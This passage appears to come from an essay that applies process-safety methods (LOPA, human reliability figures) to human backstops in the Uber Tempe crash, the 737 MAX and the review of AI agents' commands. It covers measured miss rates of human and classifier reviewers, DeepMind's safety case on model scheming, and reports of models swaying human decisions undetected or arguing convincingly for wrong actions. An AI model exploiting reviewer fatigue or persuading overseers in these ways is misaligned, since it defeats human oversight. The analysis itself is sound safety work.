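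For the depot's alarm, this could mean the following programme. The last column is a proposed rule for withdrawing the LOPA credit:

| What to maintain | How | Withdraw the credit when |
|---|---|---|
| A clear alarm | Remove alarms that need no action, and make this one look and sound different from routine messages | It regularly arrives in a flood or sounds falsely |
| A response guide | Put it one click from the alarm on the operator's screen | The plant has changed and the guide hasn't |
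| Trained staff | Include everyone who covers for holidays and illness | An untrained person is on duty |
| Practice | Drill each operator on each credited alarm every year | Drills are overdue, or the results no longer support the claimed PFD |
| Working equipment | Test everything from the sensor to the valve | A test is overdue or a fault is still open |
| Independent checks | Audit after one year and then every five years | The auditor can't find the records |

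Reducing the number of alarms takes engineering time, since somebody has to decide what each one is for. If the alarm's set point is too close to the normal filling level, ripples or warm weather can set it off, and operators will learn to distrust it. A site that lowers the set point may therefore have to lower the normal level as well and lose some storage capacity.

Operators need practice even when a guide is available on the screen. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, points out that they often won't have time to read it when the alarm sounds. Initial training therefore includes reading the guide, classroom or simulator work, and discussion of why the action matters and what choices the operator may face. Operators then have to practise until the response is automatic. A drill at the real equipment can also reveal that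 somebody has locked the valve or taken the wrench needed to turn it.

Bridges suggests one drill a year for each operator and alarm, but allows a site to replace the drills with expert judgement after the first year or two. That seems risky, because drills keep operators in practice as well as measuring their performance. In Bridges and colleagues' formula, practising every other year instead of every year raises the PFD of a slightly tired operator under high stress from 0.088 to about 0.13, so the response no longer qualifies.

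Auditors should visit the control room as well as check the files. *Buncefield – the human factors* (Macleod, 2025) describes an alarm clock on a supervisor's desk at Buncefield. Staff set it to ring when a tank should be nearly full, because they didn't trust the gauges or the high-level switches. A visitor who asked about the clock could have learned more than the auditors did from the written procedures.

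Suppose the depot has dealt with the operator's filling errors and bought a trip with a PFD of 0.01. If the alarm response works nine times out of ten, the calculated frequency of overflows from a stuck gauge is 0.0001 a year, which just meets the depot's target. Withdrawing credit for the response immediately raises that figure to 0.001, above the target. If the credit was withdrawn because drills were overdue, the depot can test all eight operators in about two hours and restore it if they pass. If it was withdrawn because the alarm keeps arriving in a flood of others, the repair may take months, and until then the depot needs another independent safeguard or has to stop filling the tank.

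## Human backstops in automated and AI systems

Companies outside the process industries also rely on people, called human backstops, to catch the failures of cars, aircraft and AI systems, often without estimating how reliable those people are. The tests for an operator's response at a process plant still make sense here, especially whether the person gets a clear cue, has an effective action to take and has enough time to take it.

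### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

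Uber's design relied heavily on the assumption that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time. When hard braking was needed to avoid a collision, the software held back the brakes for one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, the software only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

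| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, after which a driver could see her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes | Still looking down |
| 1 | Brakes still held back | Looks up |
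| 0.2 | Alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification, so it could not predict where she was going.

The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so a driver who saw the woman as the car left the bend would have had about 1.9 seconds to start braking. The NTSB puts the time available to an attentive operator at 2 to 4 seconds. The alert came far too late to serve as a cue to brake.

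The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. But Uber could have expected some loss of attention, because the operator had completed this route 73 times with the automation on. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the camera inside the car, and Uber had removed the second operator from each vehicle five months before the crash.

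Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the accident, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that Uber had turned off a better protection layer than the one it relied on.

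Bridges and colleagues want more than five minutes for an operator's response, even from a control room, so they would never credit one that has only a few seconds. That minimum is too strict for ordinary driving, in which people brake within a second or two every day, but those people are already steering and watching the road. An operator who has had nothing to do for 19 minutes may need most of the available time just to understand what is happening.

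When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in the car and kept the Volvo's braking switched on. It gradually removed the one-second delay and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also relied on people to respond quickly, in this case trained airline pilots. The 737 MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, and one faulty sensor was enough to set it off. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

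According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and immediately counter it with the normal controls. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. According to ThePrint, the assumed times were one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

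Both Lion Air crews that faced the fault, on the accident flight and the evening before, first responded after about eight seconds, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The earlier crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, while the crew that crashed never did.

The time available is hard to state as a single figure. When the pilots raised the nose with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. On the accident flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. They had much longer than four seconds, but they spent that time struggling to control the aircraft.

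#### What Boeing tested

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but under much easier conditions than MCAS could create. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes tests in which the stabiliser moved by 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees. Boeing also did not consider that MCAS might activate repeatedly.

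The simulator tests left out the other effects of a faulty sensor as well. On the real flights, the same false signal made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. Under LOPA, their response would not count as independent of the initiating event, because the failure that made it necessary also made it harder.

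Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the Lion Air crew did not know the system existed. Indonesian investigators quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) said that the lack of guidance in manuals and training made it harder to respond correctly. The investigators also acknowledged that Boeing's assumptions had been consistent with the industry's guidelines.

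#### A hazard rating that already included the pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on the pilots responding as Boeing assumed. Because of that rating, the rules did not require Boeing to draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to the hazard, which might have cast doubt on the assumption. A HAZOP team avoids counting on people before it has assessed how bad a hazard is by tracing each cause to its consequence as if nobody intervened.

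A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the earlier Lion Air crew by telling the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain eventually used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor and flew on to Jakarta. As at Buncefield, the rescue helped to hide a fault that needed repair. The captain's reports did not mention the shaking control column or the cutout switches, and the next crew took over the aircraft with the fault still present.

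After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told pilots to turn the motor off and leave it off. Knowing this was not enough once the Ethiopian aircraft was in a bad state. The crew appears to have turned the motor off, but the nose was still heavy, and the flight data suggest that the motor was back on shortly before the crash.

Three crews faced the fault and two crashed. If crews failed only one time in ten, the chance of two or more failures in three attempts would be less than 3%. These flights are not a fair sample, since people examine them because of the crashes, but they do not support treating the crews' response as nearly certain.

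The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods to validate assumptions about how pilots respond, and then make those methods part of certification. A joint FAA-industry study had already called for better methods in 2002.

### Why the number of demands matters

Sensor failures like these are rare, and so is a stuck gauge at the petrol tank in the LOPA example. The usual credit of 0.1 suits such rare demands. But an AI agent carries out tasks by running commands or using other software, and a person who checks its work may see a hazardous proposal several times a week.

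Suppose an agent proposes 120 hazardous actions a year, and a human reviewer misses 10% of them:

$$120 \times 0.1 = 12 \text{ per year}$$

If the company tolerates one such action per century, the reviewer's miss rate has to be

$$\frac{0.01}{120} \approx 0.00008$$

This is 1,200 times lower than 0.1. The same reviewer would meet the target if hazardous proposals came once in ten years:

| Hazardous proposals a year | Get through with a miss rate of 0.1 | Miss rate needed for one a century |
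|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 a year | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 a year | 0.01 |
| 12 | 1.2 a year | 0.0008 |
| 120 | 12 a year | 0.00008 |

A reviewer who handles 120 proposals a year is more like an operator who fills a tank every week than one who answers a rare alarm. Even the lowest error rate the nuclear handbook gives for written procedures, 0.001, is 12 times too high.

Nobody could demonstrate such a low miss rate in practice either. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 36,000 tests without a miss, or 300 years at 120 tests a year.

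Even if only one in ten of the 12 actions did harm, the company would still have 1.2 harmful actions a year, or 120 times its target. It would do better to reduce the number of hazardous actions that reach the reviewer. Suppose it takes away the agent's permission to carry out 99% of them, and an automatic check stops nine in ten of the rest. The reviewer then sees 0.12 a year and lets through 0.012, or about one in 80 years. This almost meets the target with the same reviewer, provided the reviewer and the automatic check fail independently.

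### Combining a person with an AI checker

The AI can also be the checker. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can make a laboratory safer by catching hazards that people overlook. Radpour was responding to researchers who judged current models unsafe for laboratory work because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, the share that both miss is

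$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

For a tired person who finds only half the hazards, adding the AI cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

The arithmetic is right if the person and the AI fail independently. Radpour expects this because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. That rules out some shared causes of failure, but both may still read the same incomplete description of an experiment, and both may find an unusual hazard hard to recognise. Radpour offers no measurement of how often they miss the same hazards.

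THERP's dependence equations give an idea of how much this could matter:

| Dependence | Both miss, if the AI checks after the person | Both miss, if the person checks after the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6% | 6% |
| Low | 7% | 7% |
| Moderate | 8% | 9% |
| High | 13% | 18% |
| Complete | 20% | 30% |

If the AI misses everything that the person misses, the pair misses the same 20% as the person alone. The 30% is worse than having no AI, because it describes a person who stops looking and accepts the AI's answer, and so also misses some hazards that they would have found unaided. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises.

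The person also has to believe the AI when it is right. If the person wrongly dismisses one correct warning in five, the AI's useful detection rate falls from 70% to 56%, and the pair misses about 9% even if the two are fully independent. False alarms give people a reason to dismiss the next warning, though Radpour treats them as mere friction.

An AI that finds 70% of hazards is probably worth having, but a combined miss rate of 6% for the AI and the people checking it is the best case. A laboratory could get closer to that rate by having people write down the hazards they see before they look at the AI's list. It could then count the planted hazards that both missed, to measure the rate instead of assuming it.

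#### Evidence from medicine

Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is a large benefit, but the error rate was still 55% of the original. The AI may have missed the same cases as the doctors, or the doctors may have ignored good advice, and the two percentages don't show which. They also concern an AI that helps doctors, so a hospital that wants doctors to catch the AI's mistakes would have to measure that separately.

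### People who approve an AI agent's commands

More direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

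A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, approving those 97 is correct, and Anthropic thinks most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's engineers had also seen "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

To find the miss rate, somebody has to show people commands that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this, and the website Hyrax reports the results. The last column applies each miss rate to the invented agent with 120 hazardous actions a year:

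| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Missed | Would get through each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 143 of 1,053 | 86% | 104 |
| Automatic classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 11% | 13 |

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

On these figures, the people would receive no credit as a protection layer, and the classifier would just miss the usual 0.1 probability of failure on demand. If both checked every command and failed independently, about 11 hazardous actions a year would still get through. That is hardly better than the classifier alone, and neither arrangement comes close to one failure a century.

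If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This seems a sensible way to deal with false alarms, but it also means the person may have to judge the most suspicious commands late in a long session, when the test suggests people are least likely to catch them.

The results may not apply to every kind of review. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Many of those rejections probably concern what the user wants rather than safety. Still, a plan is a single decision about a whole task, and people may give it more thought than they give the fiftieth command. A trained reviewer who sees five important requests a day could perform much better than the people in the test. A company that relies on such a reviewer should test them in the same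 way.

### Oversight in Google DeepMind's safety case

AI developers also rely on human oversight when they argue that a model is safe to use inside the company. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, for its earlier model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument is that normal oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

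Six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object that it relies on human oversight without justification. The safety case does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the system down. A LOPA analyst would need the same details before crediting an operator as a safeguard.

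Barrett and colleagues also dispute that normal oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The bad change had passed through the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

The comparison with employees is weak in other ways. An AI system can work faster than people and produce more than they can review. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If AI also helps write the software that monitors AI, the oversight is no longer independent of what it is supposed to monitor.

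Google DeepMind had acknowledged several of these problems, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company used the safety case for a real deployment decision or only as research. Their objections show that the safety case, much like the HAZOP entry "operator will notice and stop the transfer", does not adequately justify the credit it takes for oversight, though they do not show that the oversight would fail.

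### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

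Under the 2024 text, this applies to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore check which date now applies to its system.

Article 14 does not set a maximum miss rate for the people who oversee a system, or require companies to measure the actual rate. The nearest equivalent is the note on operator reliability in the 2004 text of IEC 61511. A provider could meet the wording of Article 14 with a good display and a stop button without knowing how often anyone would press the button in time.

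Researchers are trying to define effective oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A PFD has a similar purpose, though they do not set a number. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing the system must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions and attention, and intend to reduce the risk. A different condition was missing in each of the two accidents. The operator in Tempe could have braked but wasn't watching, while the Lion Air pilots were trying to save the aircraft but didn't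 know what was pushing its nose down.

### A specification for a human backstop

These conditions and the process-plant tests lead to much the same list of things to write down. In this invented example, an AI agent maintains a company's customer database and may ask to delete records:

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A signal that points to the hazardous action | The agent asks to delete more than 1,000 records |
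| Action | One step that the person can take alone and that works | The engineer rejects the request, which blocks the deletion |
| Time | A measured response time, shorter than the time available | The deletion waits, so there is no deadline |
| Independence | Information that does not come from the AI | The engineer compares the request with a list that another team keeps |
| Workload | The most requests one person may handle | Five a day |
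| Tested miss rate | Results from planted hazards during normal work | Engineers missed 2 out of 80 |
| Safe state | What happens if nobody responds | The deletion does not run |

The engineers' observed miss rate is 2.5%, and the true rate is below 8% with 95% confidence. That supports the usual credit of 0.1. But the company also has to estimate how often the agent will make hazardous requests. At 1.2 a year, a miss rate of 8% would let one through about every ten years. The company should therefore keep backup copies, so that a wrong deletion does less damage.

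The planted requests should be mixed in with real ones, without warning, because an engineer who knows about the test will look harder. Enough of them should come late in a shift or after many harmless requests, when people are likely to perform worst. Anthropic's test would have shown somewhat better results if it had covered only the start of each session.

Like depot operators, reviewers also need to feel free to stop the work, even when a manager wants the agent to finish by Friday.

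A safe state is easy to provide when the AI has to wait for permission, but harder when the system is already controlling something that moves. In the Tempe car, the safe state could have been automatic braking. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but MCAS could have stayed off when the two sensors disagreed, as they did on both accident flights. If no safe state exists, the person has to act every time, and the company should operate the system only if that person's tested miss rate is low enough for the number of demands.

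### Where AI differs from a stuck gauge

This specification works best for hazards listed in advance. A gauge fails in a few familiar ways, but an AI agent may do harm through a series of harmless-looking steps that nobody anticipated. LOPA gives no credit for diagnosing a novel fault, which is what a reviewer has to do when the only sign of trouble is that something seems vaguely wrong. The company can make the list of hazards more complete by restricting what the agent can do, though this also makes the agent less useful.

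How quickly people respond matters less if the agent has to wait for their approval. If they only monitor it while it works, a response within a few minutes may be too late, as Knight Capital's losses suggest.

An AI can also argue for the wrong action, whereas the stuck gauge at Buncefield misled the supervisors only by showing a false reading. A reviewer may find an agent's explanation convincing because the agent is good at writing explanations, so the database engineer in the example should check the other team's list before reading what the agent has written. Planted tests should include persuasive explanations too, or the measured miss rate will be too low.

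Test results also go out of date faster, because a company may replace its AI model every few months, while the depot may keep the same gauge for years. Barrett and colleagues point out that safety evidence for one version does not automatically apply to the next. Even if the reviewers stay the same, the mistakes they have to catch will have changed, so the company should repeat the tests after each significant update.

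The number of hazardous actions may be the hardest quantity to estimate. A depot can look up how often its gauge has stuck, and different gauges usually stick at different times. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a hundred agents could all propose the same harmful action on the same morning. An average of 120 hazardous actions a year might mean two or three a week, or none for months and then 120 in an hour. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten in the first case would probably do much worse in the second.
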